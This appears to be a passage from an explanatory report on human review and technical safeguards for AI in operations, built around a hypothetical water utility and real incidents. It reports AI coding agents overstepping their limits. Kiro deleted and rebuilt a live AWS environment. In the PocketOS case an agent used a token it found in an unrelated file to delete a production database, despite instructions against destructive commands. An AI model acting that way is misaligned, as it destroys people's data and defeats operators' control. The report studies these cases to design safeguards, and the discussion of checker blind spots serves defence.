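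Taking over is hard for an operator who has only been watching, because they have less practice and know less about what the plant is doing. The most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators have the fewest chances to practise. Bainbridge based her argument on conventional automation, but it does not depend on how the automatic system works.

### Whether supervising agents weakens the supervisor

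Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and summarise it as "oversight degrades the overseer". They point out that an agent's user must both get the work done and check the agent's steps. The agent generates plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can read them, so the user comes to rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will follow its plan. According to the paper, the user gradually loses the habits of critical thinking that checking requires.

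The paper is a position paper, and the evidence for its premises varies:

| Premise | Status |
|---|---|
| People accept wrong suggestions from automated systems | Measured in repeated experiments, many of them in medicine |
| Attention falls as approval requests accumulate | Measured by Anthropic within single sessions |
| Long use of AI weakens critical thinking | Partly measured, but mostly in tasks other than supervising agents, such as writing essays |
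| Supervising agents therefore weakens the ability to supervise them | Conjecture, based on Bainbridge and on studies of other uses of AI |
| Careless approvals enter the training data and teach agents to produce output that people approve without scrutiny | Conjecture, which the paper calls a potential feedback loop |

One objection is that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent partway through a plan asks for permission to act. Adapting to agents may therefore be harder, but people might still manage it. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same supervisors for months and test how many errors they catch at the beginning and the end.

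A utility can change how it organises review before it has that answer. Reviewers' attention can fall within a single session, which is reason enough to limit the number of requests they receive. The slower loss of manual skill matters most when operators have to run the pumps without the AI.

### The review load at the water utility

If the invented utility's operators spent two minutes reviewing each of its 2,000 daily decisions, they would use about 67 of their combined 72 working hours a day. If 2% of the decisions are wrong and the operators catch 60% of the errors, they would still approve 16 of the 40 errors each day.

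Queues would form even on quiet days. The three operators can clear 1.5 requests a minute, and requests arrive at an average of 1.4 a minute. If requests arrive at random and some reviews take much longer than others, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of nearly eight minutes. Halving the arrival rate would cut the average wait to about 15 seconds. Short delays therefore depend on spare capacity, which can look like idle time on a staffing plan.

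In a storm, the AI proposes many changes at once. Suppose requests arrive at six a minute for 30 minutes, or 180 in total. Operators who clear 1.5 a minute get through 45 in that time, so 135 are still waiting when the burst ends. The last request in line waits 135/1.5 = 90 minutes.

Delays become dangerous long before that. A request that arrives t minutes into the storm waits about 3t minutes, so one that arrives after five minutes waits about 15, which is as long as the nearly empty tank lasts at seven in the morning. If ordinary requests keep arriving at 1.4 a minute after the storm, the operators need about 20 hours to clear the backlog.

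Keeping up with the storm would take 12 operators. Reading faster would leave only 30 seconds for each request, which is too short. Sorting the queue by urgency is more practical. If one request in ten is urgent, those arrive at 0.6 a minute, and three operators can deal with them almost at once. The other requests then wait even longer, so the utility needs to know in advance what each pump does while its request waits.

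### The San Francisco blackout

A review queue of this kind contributed to traffic jams in San Francisco on December 20, 2025. A fire at an electrical substation cut power to almost a third of the city, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. But sometimes a car sent a request for a remote human assistant to confirm that it could cross, and stayed where it was until it received an answer.

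Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company had introduced these confirmations as a precaution early in its deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages. On December 20, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but the number of requests rose sharply and a backlog formed. Filings with the state regulator by Waymo (2026) and the city's transport agency, in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), give the sequence:

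| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Noon | The first signals go dark, and Waymo's cars cross them without notable trouble |
| 2:20 pm | The first fire crew reaches the substation and finds a Waymo car blocking traffic |
| 3 pm | Waymo calls some cars back because its own facilities have lost power |
| 5 pm | Confirmation requests rise far above the usual number, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 pm | Dispatchers send out an ambulance, which a stalled Waymo car delays by 40 minutes |
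| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives the most reports of problems with driverless cars |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the others, at least 63 according to the SFCTA, the county's transport planning authority. Waymo points out that some stops had other causes, such as congestion, so 1,593 is not a count of unanswered requests. The company has not published how many requests the cars made or how long they waited for answers.

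The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Stalled Waymo cars blocked public transport vehicles in seven of the 42 incidents. The SFMTA cautions that it cannot fully separate the effects of the stalled cars from those of the blackout in its records, and that staff probably left many incidents unrecorded because they were busy.

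Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The blackout had overloaded both the people who answered requests from the cars and the people who were supposed to help when a car got stuck.

Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for some 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). That may be plenty when cars ask for help rarely and at different times, but in the blackout many cars had the same problem at once. Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars.

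The order in which assistants answered requests may also have mattered. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith speculates that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could have made the delays much longer than the staff shortage alone would have. He also notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, in which case helping a blocked car achieves nothing until the one in front has moved.

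Waiting for a person was a hazard, because a car stopped in an intersection is unsafe. The designers had treated waiting as the cautious choice, which was reasonable for one car that got a prompt answer but not for dozens of cars stopped on streets that ambulances needed.

Waymo's main change was to reduce the number of requests its cars send to staff. Chinmay Jain of Waymo told a city hearing that staff can now mark a region as blacked out, so cars there no longer need to send requests at dark signals (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). One person can thus decide for the whole area, but a mistake would affect every car there, so this decision deserves more care than one about a single crossing did. Waymo also added an alert for sudden rises in requests, extra training for hotline staff and a system for setting priorities.

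At that hearing, on March 2, 2026, a Waymo manager took "full responsibility for the communication gaps" that night. According to the SFCTA, the company declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many remote operators it has. The Voice of San Francisco reported that Supervisor Bilal Mahmood contrasted the long hold times with a legal standard of 30 seconds.

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey opened an inquiry into how seven driverless-vehicle companies use remote assistants. None disclosed how often the assistants step in, but all seven claimed that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice from an assistant. Markey's office says that a federal investigation of an incident involving a Waymo car casts doubt on this claim. This suggests that human review can add errors as well as delays.

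Waymo's cars have caused jams again since then. After gridlock on July 4, 2026, the city's mayor called for statewide standards for driverless cars during major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). In November, the company paused its San Francisco service because several cars could not get through flooded streets (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). The November jams are not evidence that the changes to remote assistance failed, because a flooded street is a different problem from a dark traffic signal.

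### Warnings on individual cases

Warnings attached to individual cases have some of the most direct evidence among remedies for automation bias. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial with 72 physicians trained in AI. They evaluated six cases with suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and an accuracy rating for each case, shown with a red, yellow or green light. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

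Each rating was an average across three language models from different families. This remedy therefore works only as well as those models detect errors, and a green light on a wrong answer could make reviewers less careful. The trial tested the general accuracy figure and the lights together, so it cannot show which of them helped.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A reviewer can also record a decision before seeing the AI's. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's DBMI, reports that people, even physicians, deferred to the AI more when they saw its recommendation first. The physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues answered first and still gave up a third of their right answers when the AI wrongly disagreed. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, AI helped whether it gave the first opinion or the second.

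So deciding first is a sensible precaution, but its effect is limited. It also takes longer, because the reviewer has to work through the whole problem. For example, an operator at the utility might choose which valve to close before the screen shows the AI's choice. Operators could do this for ten dangerous commands a day, but not for 1,200 pump commands.

General advice to stop and think again has less support. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* cites a 2014 trial with medical students in which "cognitive forcing", a set of techniques for making people question their first diagnosis, did not reduce errors.

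### Showing what an action touches

A request to "close valve 14" gives a reviewer little to judge. The screen could also show which streets will lose water, whether a hospital is among the customers, what the nearest gauges read and how long reopening would take. The evidence that such details help reviewers is indirect. Anthropic's users reject plans far more often than single commands, perhaps because a plan shows what the agent is trying to do, but people also reject plans for reasons of taste unrelated to safety.

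These facts should come from the utility's own maps and meters. More explanation from the AI could make the review worse, as the sources did in the study by Chanda and colleagues. *AI Consilium* also cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

### Planted test errors

An operator can check whether reviewers are still paying attention by planting known errors among the real cases. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this and suggest that a missed error should lead to a break, a change of task or more training. Anthropic's experiment used the same method to measure how many dangerous commands its testers caught. No dangerous command ran when a tester approved a planted request, and a utility would need the same protection.

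If the utility plants two errors a day and its reviewers catch 36 of 60 in a month, their true catch rate is probably between 47% and 71%. That range is narrow enough to reveal a serious problem, but not a small decline. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, or the result will be a poor guide to how well reviewers catch real errors.

Planting errors may also help reviewers stay alert, because people tend to overlook what they rarely find. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Two planted errors a day would make up 5% of 40 cases, but among 2,000 decisions they would hardly change how rare errors are.

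Planting errors is a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge. If managers use the results to punish individuals, reviewers may start rejecting anything doubtful to protect their scores.

### Two-person approval

If two reviewers each catch 60% of errors and their misses are independent, together they catch 84%, and the number of errors that get past review at the utility falls from 16 a day to about six. But two operators with the same training and the same screen will often miss the same error, and a second reviewer who can see that a colleague has approved a command may barely look at it. The utility should therefore hide the first decision from the second reviewer and, if possible, give the two reviewers different sources of information.

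Two-person approval also doubles the work. Requiring it for all 2,000 decisions would take 133 hours a day, almost twice the time the operators have available. It makes sense only for a short list of commands with severe consequences.

### Rotation and breaks

Mitchell and colleagues also recommend breaks and rotating people between tasks, but give no figures for the effect. The falling refusal rate in Anthropic's experiment supports the idea indirectly. At two minutes per request, an operator would reach 50 requests after an hour and 40 minutes, so a utility could try changing reviewers every hour. The experiment did not test whether breaks restore attention, and the testers who saw more than 50 requests may have differed from the others. The utility could plant errors to check whether its rotation helps.

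After each handover, the new reviewer has to learn what is happening in the network, so during a storm it may be better to keep the same person on a developing incident and pass routine requests to someone else.

### Reviewing fewer but graver cases

Sending reviewers only the most serious cases is the remedy with the clearest effect on their workload. Security analysts already tend to divide their work this way. Thurner and colleagues found that most of their interviewees valued language models for repetitive tasks such as writing reports, but a majority rejected them for core decisions such as analysing an incident.

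Suppose eight of the utility's 40 daily errors are grave. If the operators review all 2,000 decisions and catch 60% of the errors, they miss about three grave errors each day. Now suppose they review only the 200 most dangerous decisions, which include all eight grave errors, and spend ten minutes on each. This takes 33 hours instead of 67. If the extra time per decision lets them catch 90% of the grave errors, they miss fewer than one each day on average.

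The drawback is that all 32 lesser errors go through unless ordinary software stops them. Also, if the list of dangerous decisions misses two of the eight grave errors, between two and three grave errors pass each day, and most of the benefit is lost. The utility should therefore keep reviewing a small random sample of decisions not on the list, and add any type of command that proves more dangerous than expected.

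## Limiting what the system can do

Human review covers only the decisions that reach a person, and even careful reviewers miss some errors. Operators also need limits that hold when the model is wrong and no one catches the error. Access rules, ordinary software and physical equipment can enforce these limits without any assessment of the model's reasoning. In two recent cases, a coding agent deleted a live system because these limits were missing or too loose.

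### The Cost Explorer interruption

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their AWS spending, stopped working in one of the two AWS regions in mainland China. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the outage lasted 13 hours and began after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, which summarises the newspaper's account, Kiro chose to delete the environment and rebuild it. AWS treated such tools as an extension of the engineer and gave them the same permissions. The engineers also did not need a second person's approval, which is normally required.

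Amazon denies that AI caused the interruption and blames "misconfigured access controls". It says the same problem could occur with any developer tool or manual action, and that no customer contacted it about the interruption. The company told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro requests authorisation by default before acting.

The two accounts are largely compatible. In its statement, Amazon did not say whether Kiro chose the deletion, and the Financial Times also reported that the permissions were too broad. An engineer with the same access could have made the same mistake, but an agent that inherits that access can make it even when the engineer did not intend to delete anything. AWS has since made peer review mandatory for access to production, the live systems that customers use.

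Amazon's later outages led to a similar dispute. Fortune (2026) reported in March that internal documents had originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that someone removed the reference before a meeting. Amazon said that only one of those incidents involved AI, and that its systems had let an engineering team's error spread further than it should have.

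### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company whose software car rental businesses use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. On April 24, 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page, a coding agent deleted its production database. The agent was Cursor, running the model Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, describes what happened:

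1. The agent was working in staging, a separate environment for tests, when a credential did not match.
2. It searched for another credential and found a token, a kind of password for software, in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains.
3. The agent used the token to tell Railway, the company that hosted the database, to delete a storage volume. Railway's software obeyed at once and asked for no confirmation.
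4. The volume held the production database and its backups. The deletion took nine seconds.

The next morning, people arrived to collect rental cars and the businesses had no record of them. Crane restored a three-month-old copy and helped customers reconstruct later bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway recovered the missing data by April 27 (Tom's Hardware, *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*, 2026).

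The agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands unless a user asked for them. When Crane demanded an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model generates such an explanation after the event, so it does not reliably show what led to the command. But the deletion is good evidence that a written instruction does not work as a limit.

| Protection | Cost Explorer | PocketOS |
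|---|---|---|
| Permission | A role for Kiro that cannot delete a production environment | A token that can change domains and nothing else |
| Confirmation | A second engineer's approval before the deletion | Approval by phone or another channel that the agent cannot use |
| Separate backups | Little help, since neither account mentions lost data | No help against the deletion, but PocketOS could have restored recent data itself |

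Crane also suggests making the user type the volume's name before deleting it. That would slow down a person, but an agent that can read the name can also type it.

### Least privilege and separate identities

Under the principle of least privilege, each person or program has only the permissions its task requires. At the hypothetical water utility, the AI that ranks alarms needs only read access to the alarms. The pump scheduler needs write access to the pumps, but not to the valves that isolate a main.

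The PocketOS case shows two ways a permission can be broader than it looks. Crane says that Railway's tokens could not be restricted. Writing for Railway, Abdelwahab replies in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that narrower tokens existed, but that the process for creating a token did not make clear which to choose. The narrower tokens he describes work only in certain places, such as one project or environment. A company's web domains usually belong to its production environment, so a token confined to production might still have allowed the deletion. Limiting the types of operation the token could perform would have prevented it.

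An agent can also use any credential it finds, including those its owner never meant it to use. The utility should run each agent on a machine that stores no passwords or tokens except the agent's own. Tokens that expire after a few minutes also help, because one left in an old file will no longer work.

Each agent should have its own identity instead of using an employee's. The utility can then give it fewer permissions than the employee, see in the logs whether the agent or the employee sent a command, and block the agent without locking out the employee. Kiro had no such separation, according to the Financial Times.

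Least privilege cannot stop an agent from making mistakes within its task. For example, a scheduler with permission to start pumps can still start the wrong one. Permissions that are too narrow also encourage staff to issue a broad access token in an emergency, which they may then forget to revoke.

### Rate limits and hard bounds

A rate limit restricts how many actions a system can take in a given time. It protects against errors that add up, such as an agent wrongly closing one work order after another. With a limit of five closures an hour, an agent that starts failing at 10 pm and goes unnoticed until 6 am can close at most 40 orders. A rate limit would not have saved the PocketOS database, because the agent needed only one command to delete it.

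A single limit on commands per hour is hard to set. The utility's AI sends about 50 pump commands an hour on an ordinary day, but in the storm described earlier it proposed six changes a minute, or 360 an hour. A limit of 100 an hour could have blocked necessary changes. Separate limits for each type of action work better. For example, the utility could allow hundreds of small speed adjustments but only two valve closures in ten minutes.

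A hard bound restricts the values in a command. The pump controller can reject any speed above the motor's rated maximum, or any change so sudden that the pressure surge could burst a pipe. The check should run in the controller or in software between it and the AI, where the model's output cannot alter it.

Bounds don't block harmful commands within the permitted range, such as the one that drained the leaking drum in Vyas and Mercangöz's simulated plant. Two commands can also be harmless separately but dangerous together, for example if each closes one of the two pipes that supply a hospital. To catch this, the software has to check the resulting state of the network as well as each command.

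### Dry runs and delayed execution

A dry run shows what a command would do without carrying it out. Railway's website similarly collects a user's changes and displays them for review before any take effect. At the utility, a computer model of the pipe network could calculate the pressure in every street after a proposed valve closure. If nobody is there to read the result, software can check it against a fixed rule, such as a minimum of 1.5 bar in every street.

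The result of a check is only as accurate as the model of the network, and the result can go out of date. During the DynamoDB outage, an Enactor made a correct check but then waited so long that the result was no longer valid. The software should therefore repeat the check just before the command takes effect, or cancel the command if anything relevant has changed.

Delaying a command leaves time to cancel it. Before the PocketOS incident, Railway held deletions for 48 hours when a user made them on its website, but not when a program sent the same command. Abdelwahab writes that the delay has covered both since the incident. It would have been long enough to cancel the PocketOS deletion, since Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes.

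A delay helps only if somebody notices the pending action and understands it. Michigan's MiDAS system waited 30 days before taking money, but its letters did not make clear that the agency suspected the recipients of fraud. Delays are also unsuitable for actions that keep a service running, such as starting a pump, which would be useless 48 hours late.

### Undo and separate backups

Operators can undo only some actions. *UndoBench* (2026), a test of how well agents recover from failures, sorts tasks into reversible, compensatable and irreversible. An agent compensates for an action by taking another that makes up for it but doesn't restore exactly what existed before.

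| Category | Example in *UndoBench* | Example at the water utility |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Labelling a new version of a program | Changing tomorrow's pump schedule |
| Compensatable | Sending money abroad | Closing a valve, since reopening it restores supply but some homes went without water |
| Irreversible | Sending an urgent alert to a person's pager | Sending wrongly dosed water to homes where people drink it |

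The benchmark's main test tasks interrupt the agent after a change has taken effect but before the confirmation arrives. An agent that assumes failure and tries again may pay a bill twice. One protection is to attach a unique key to each request so the receiving system can recognise a repeat. Another is to word commands so that repeating them does no harm. Repeating "set the pump to 60%" leaves the setting at 60%, whereas repeating "raise the speed by 10%" increases the speed each time.

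Backups have to survive whatever destroys the original data. In *What are best practices for backing up the production data?*, Railway staff wrote that the company was separating backups from volumes, but one of them still advised keeping an off-site copy of anything important. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) describes an Australian fund with $124 billion under management that would have lost all the data it kept with Google Cloud if it had not had a backup with another company. The deletion also removed the fund's copies in several Google regions.

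### A repair agent with built-in undo

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built undo into a group of agents that repair cloud services. Two of the agents, for detecting and diagnosing faults, can only read. A third makes repairs and a fourth reverses them. Each attempt at a repair follows these steps:

1. Software locks the system so that only one agent can change it, and records the current state.
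2. The repair agent runs up to 20 commands, with a dry run first where possible.
3. Software calculates how severe the fault is now. The score is a weighted sum of active alerts, broken service commitments and unhealthy machines.
4. If the score is no higher than before, the changes stay. If it is higher, or the system has crashed, the undo agent reverses every change in turn.

In one example, a repair installs a faulty version of a program, and the severity score rises from 15 to 30. The undo agent returns it to 15. STRATUS also rejects any command that cannot be undone, or replaces it with one that can. For instance, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. Either safeguard would have saved the PocketOS database.

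Chen and colleagues tested the system with GPT-4o on 13 repair problems:

| Version | Problems solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Full system, with undo and retry | 9 of 13 (69.2%) | 812 seconds |
| Retry without undo | 3 of 13 (23.1%) | 1,222 seconds |
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 (15.4%) | 73 seconds |

Retrying without undo solved only one more problem than a single attempt, because each failed repair left the system in a worse state for the next one. Undo therefore made the agent more effective as well as safer. But the test covered only 13 problems, so the full system's true success rate on similar problems could be anywhere from about 39% to 91%.

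On a second benchmark, STRATUS solved 9 of 18 problems. In 8 problems, it took advantage of the injected fault disappearing after a restart, which a real fault might not do. GPT-4o is several generations old, so current models would probably need fewer retries.

The guarantee is only that severity will be no higher after an attempt than before it. Severity can still rise during the attempt, and customers experience that. One of the example repairs temporarily reduces a service to zero running copies. The severity score also leaves out damage that triggers no alert, such as a false entry in a record. The guarantee depends on perfect undo, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge is still difficult in complex systems.

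Evidence from live services is scarce. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of reliability research, found that evidence for rollback and related safeguards for agents comes mainly from code repositories and test environments.

### The Simplex design

Undo comes too late for a tank that has already overflowed. For physical equipment, engineers often use a design called Simplex, which Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) applies it to controllers that learn from data. It has three parts:

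- an advanced controller, which performs well but offers no guarantee of safety;
- a safe controller, which is simple enough for engineers to verify;
- a monitor, which decides which of the two is in charge.

The advanced controller runs the equipment until the monitor calculates that the safe controller might soon be unable to prevent harm. The monitor then switches control to the safe controller. Crenshaw (2008), in a thesis that Sha supervised, explains that the combined system keeps the safety of the safe controller and gains the features of the advanced one. One of Sha's examples is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight controller for normal use and a simpler second one based on an earlier aircraft.

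Runtime assurance is the broader term for methods that monitor a system while it runs and intervene when necessary. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes filters that, without taking over from the advanced controller, alter its command just enough to keep the system within its limits. *GURU* (2026) reports that engineers have applied runtime assurance to aircraft flight control and spacecraft, and proposes a similar arrangement for teams of AI agents.

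*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the safe controller does not need to do everything the advanced one does. At the utility, the AI may save electricity and plan for tomorrow's demand, while the safe controller only has to keep the tank from overflowing or running dry. It can therefore be a program short enough for engineers to test every branch.

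The design also makes the model easier to replace. If the safety argument rests on the monitor and the safe controller, the operator can change the AI without repeating that argument. The operator still has to test how well the new AI performs, but poor performance would waste electricity rather than flood a street. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) warns that one common way of certifying such monitors does not meet the conditions for making the safety argument independent of the model, so an operator should ask a supplier to show that its safety case is independent.

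### When the monitor must switch at the water tank

Suppose the utility's tank overflows at 5 m, and the water can rise by at most 0.10 m a minute. The monitor needs one minute to detect a problem, and the inlet valve needs two minutes to close. The latest safe point for switching is

switch level = overflow level − maximum rise × (time to detect + time to act)

which gives 5 − 0.10 × (1 + 2) = 4.7 m. If the monitor waits until 4.8 m, the water can reach 5.1 m before the valve closes, and the tank overflows.

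The maximum rise has to be the most the pumps can physically produce, not what the AI usually produces. Switching at 4.88 m is early enough only if the water keeps rising at 0.04 m a minute, and the AI could start another pump a moment later and bring the rate up to 0.10 m. If the utility installs a larger pump that can raise the water by 0.15 m a minute, it also has to update the maximum rise, and the switch must come by 4.55 m.

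The 4.7 m limit leaves no margin for error. If the gauge can read 5 cm too low, the monitor should switch at a reading of 4.65 m, which means the AI can never use the top 35 cm of the tank. A valve that closes in one minute instead of two would raise the limit by 10 cm.

A filter could make better use of the tank by slowing the pumps as the water rises. At 4.85 m, for example, it could limit the rise to 0.05 m a minute, because three more minutes at that rate would bring the water to exactly 5 m. This is harder to verify than a single switch, and it works only if the pumps slow down reliably.

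The calculation fails if the monitor and the AI rely on the same faulty gauge. A gauge stuck at 4.2 m would make both treat a full tank as safe. The monitor should have its own power supply, connection to the valve, and sensor, such as a float that trips a switch at the chosen level. *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity* says that Canadian nuclear regulation requires this kind of separation between a power plant's safety and control systems.

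Closing the valve prevents the overflow, but the town still needs water afterwards, so the utility also needs a plan for running the service without the AI.

### Decisions without a safe boundary

Engineers can write down which tank levels are safe, but nobody can write a similar rule for when it is safe to stop a benefit payment. That depends on whether the person is entitled to the payment, which is what the AI is used to determine, so a monitor that could reliably recognise a wrong decision could also make the decision itself.

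Office and computing tasks often have this problem. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) proposes a gate for changes that agents make to cloud systems. It contrasts the gate with conventional safety monitors, which guard against breaches of formally defined limits. The gate has to judge whether a change makes sense, so its assurance is only probabilistic. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) calls it an open question how to adapt designs such as Simplex to language-model agents, whose failures come from faulty reasoning rather than broken hardware or explicit logic errors.

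A benefits office can still limit the harm. It could program its software not to treat an unanswered letter as evidence of fraud, to cap the share of a person's income that the office may recover, and to limit the number of adverse decisions per day. None of these limits makes a decision correct. With a limit of ten automatic fraud findings a day, MiDAS could still have issued about 6,700 in its 22 months.

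The simple, safe option could be to keep paying while a case is open. If a claim of $400 a week turns out to be fraudulent after four weeks, the office has lost $1,600, some of which it may recover. A family that wrongly loses the same money may be unable to pay the rent. But since no monitor can identify which cases need this protection, the office would have to keep paying whenever the system proposed a stop, until a person had examined the case.

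*ADMITBench* (2026) requires language models that advise industrial plants to submit each proposal as a structured record. A separate evaluator puts the record through a series of gates and reports the first one the record fails. This can block a proposal that breaks a rule, but the benchmark does not offer the formal guarantees of a verified safety system.

### A second model as the checker

When developers can't use a fixed rule to tell whether an output is right, many have another language model check it. This helps less if the two models make the same mistakes.

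If the first model errs in 1% of cases and an independent checker misses 5% of those errors, 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.05% of all cases contain undetected errors. If shared training makes the checker miss 60% of the errors, that share rises to 0.6%. At the utility, that means 12 undetected errors a day instead of one.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a general formula for two models that judge the same false claims. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

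share that both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If the errors are independent, ρ is zero and only the first term remains. Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.25 between errors in the answers of 15 models with openly available weights. With that value and error rates of 1% and 5%, the formula gives about 0.59%, so a correlation that looks modest is enough to produce the pessimistic result above. The calculation is only an illustration, because they measured this correlation at much higher error rates, but they expect errors to be more closely correlated when one model checks another's output.

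### How often models make the same mistake

Other studies have found that models' errors overlap substantially. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. This figure counts only cases where both models are already wrong, so it is not a checker's miss rate. In a test of 15 models, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

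Two models' errors can overlap much less when there are more possible wrong answers. For example, the second model Tan and colleagues tested rarely repeated the first one's consistent errors. A checker at the utility would therefore probably be better at catching invented valve numbers than wrong answers to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a main has burst.

Buying the checker from a different company helps less than one might expect. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company make more similar errors, but also that more accurate models have more correlated errors even when their makers and designs differ. Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs of models using probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal signals instead of its answers. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share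 of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The accuracy of each model mattered more than its family, so an operator should give the checker's accuracy priority over using a different supplier.

Adding more models does not solve the problem either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other. If k models have an average error correlation of φ, the number of independent votes they are worth is

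k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Kohli measured an average correlation of 0.391 among the nine models, which made them equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of similar models would be equivalent to only about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as the best single model at 71.8%. In the Colombian test, a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

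Models can also be wrong when they all agree. When Kohli's nine models were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas models with the same accuracy but independent errors would have been right in nearly every case. Some of the answers counted as errors may be reasonable readings, since Kohli deliberately included sentences on which people disagree and treated the majority view of 100 people as correct. Shared errors could be rarer on questions less open to interpretation, such as those about a pressure reading.

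Model checkers can still be useful. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode blocked most of the planted dangerous commands. But Anthropic had chosen those commands, so the result does not show how often the checker would miss a mistake that the agent made and did not detect. An operator can measure this by collecting the agent's real errors and running the checker on them.

Contradictions can reveal some of the errors that models share, without requiring a set of correct answers. Gorbett and colleagues give each model a claim and its opposite, such as "valve 14 is open" and "valve 14 is closed". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so two models that both do this share an error. After correction for a tendency to say yes, the test found 30% to 78% of the false claims that both models accepted, depending on the data set. It misses cases where both models confidently accept the false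 claim and reject the true one.

### Checks that do not use a language model

Nuclear engineers have a similar problem with conventional software, since identical copies contain the same faults. *GURU* describes their established defence as diversity of design. When checking an AI's decisions, a method that works in an entirely different way gives more diversity than a second model. At the utility, a database lookup can show whether valve 14 is on the street named in the work order, and a flow meter can show whether the valve has closed.

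*Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) tested such a combination on computer programs. Seven models voted on whether each program was correct, and one of the votes was replaced by the result of running some tests on the program. Where the models had split four to three, this raised accuracy by more than ten percentage points. Reserving the tests for close votes meant running them in only 12% to 27% of cases.

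That saves money, but it misses the errors on which the models agree. *JuryProbe* (2026) instead checks approvals against outside evidence when the risk of shared error is high. The utility can use a simpler rule, in which software looks up the valve and calculates the resulting pressures whenever the AI proposes to close a main, no matter how many models have approved the command.

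## Preparing the fallback and keeping it usable

The operator has to decide in advance what will run the service when the AI is wrong or unavailable. There are four main choices:

- stop in a safe state, as when a benefits office suspends new fraud findings;
- continue on conventional automation, such as the utility's old rule that starts a pump when the tank level drops;
- continue by hand, with operators starting the pumps themselves;
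- continue at reduced capacity, for example by asking factories to use less water so that homes and the hospital keep their supply.

The choice of fallback depends above all on whether stopping the service would cause harm. Patients keep arriving at a hospital when its software fails. A power grid must constantly match generation to consumption, and air traffic controllers must still manage aircraft already in the air during a ground stop. These services cannot stop completely, but parts of them can. For example, a hospital can postpone routine appointments while its emergency department keeps working.

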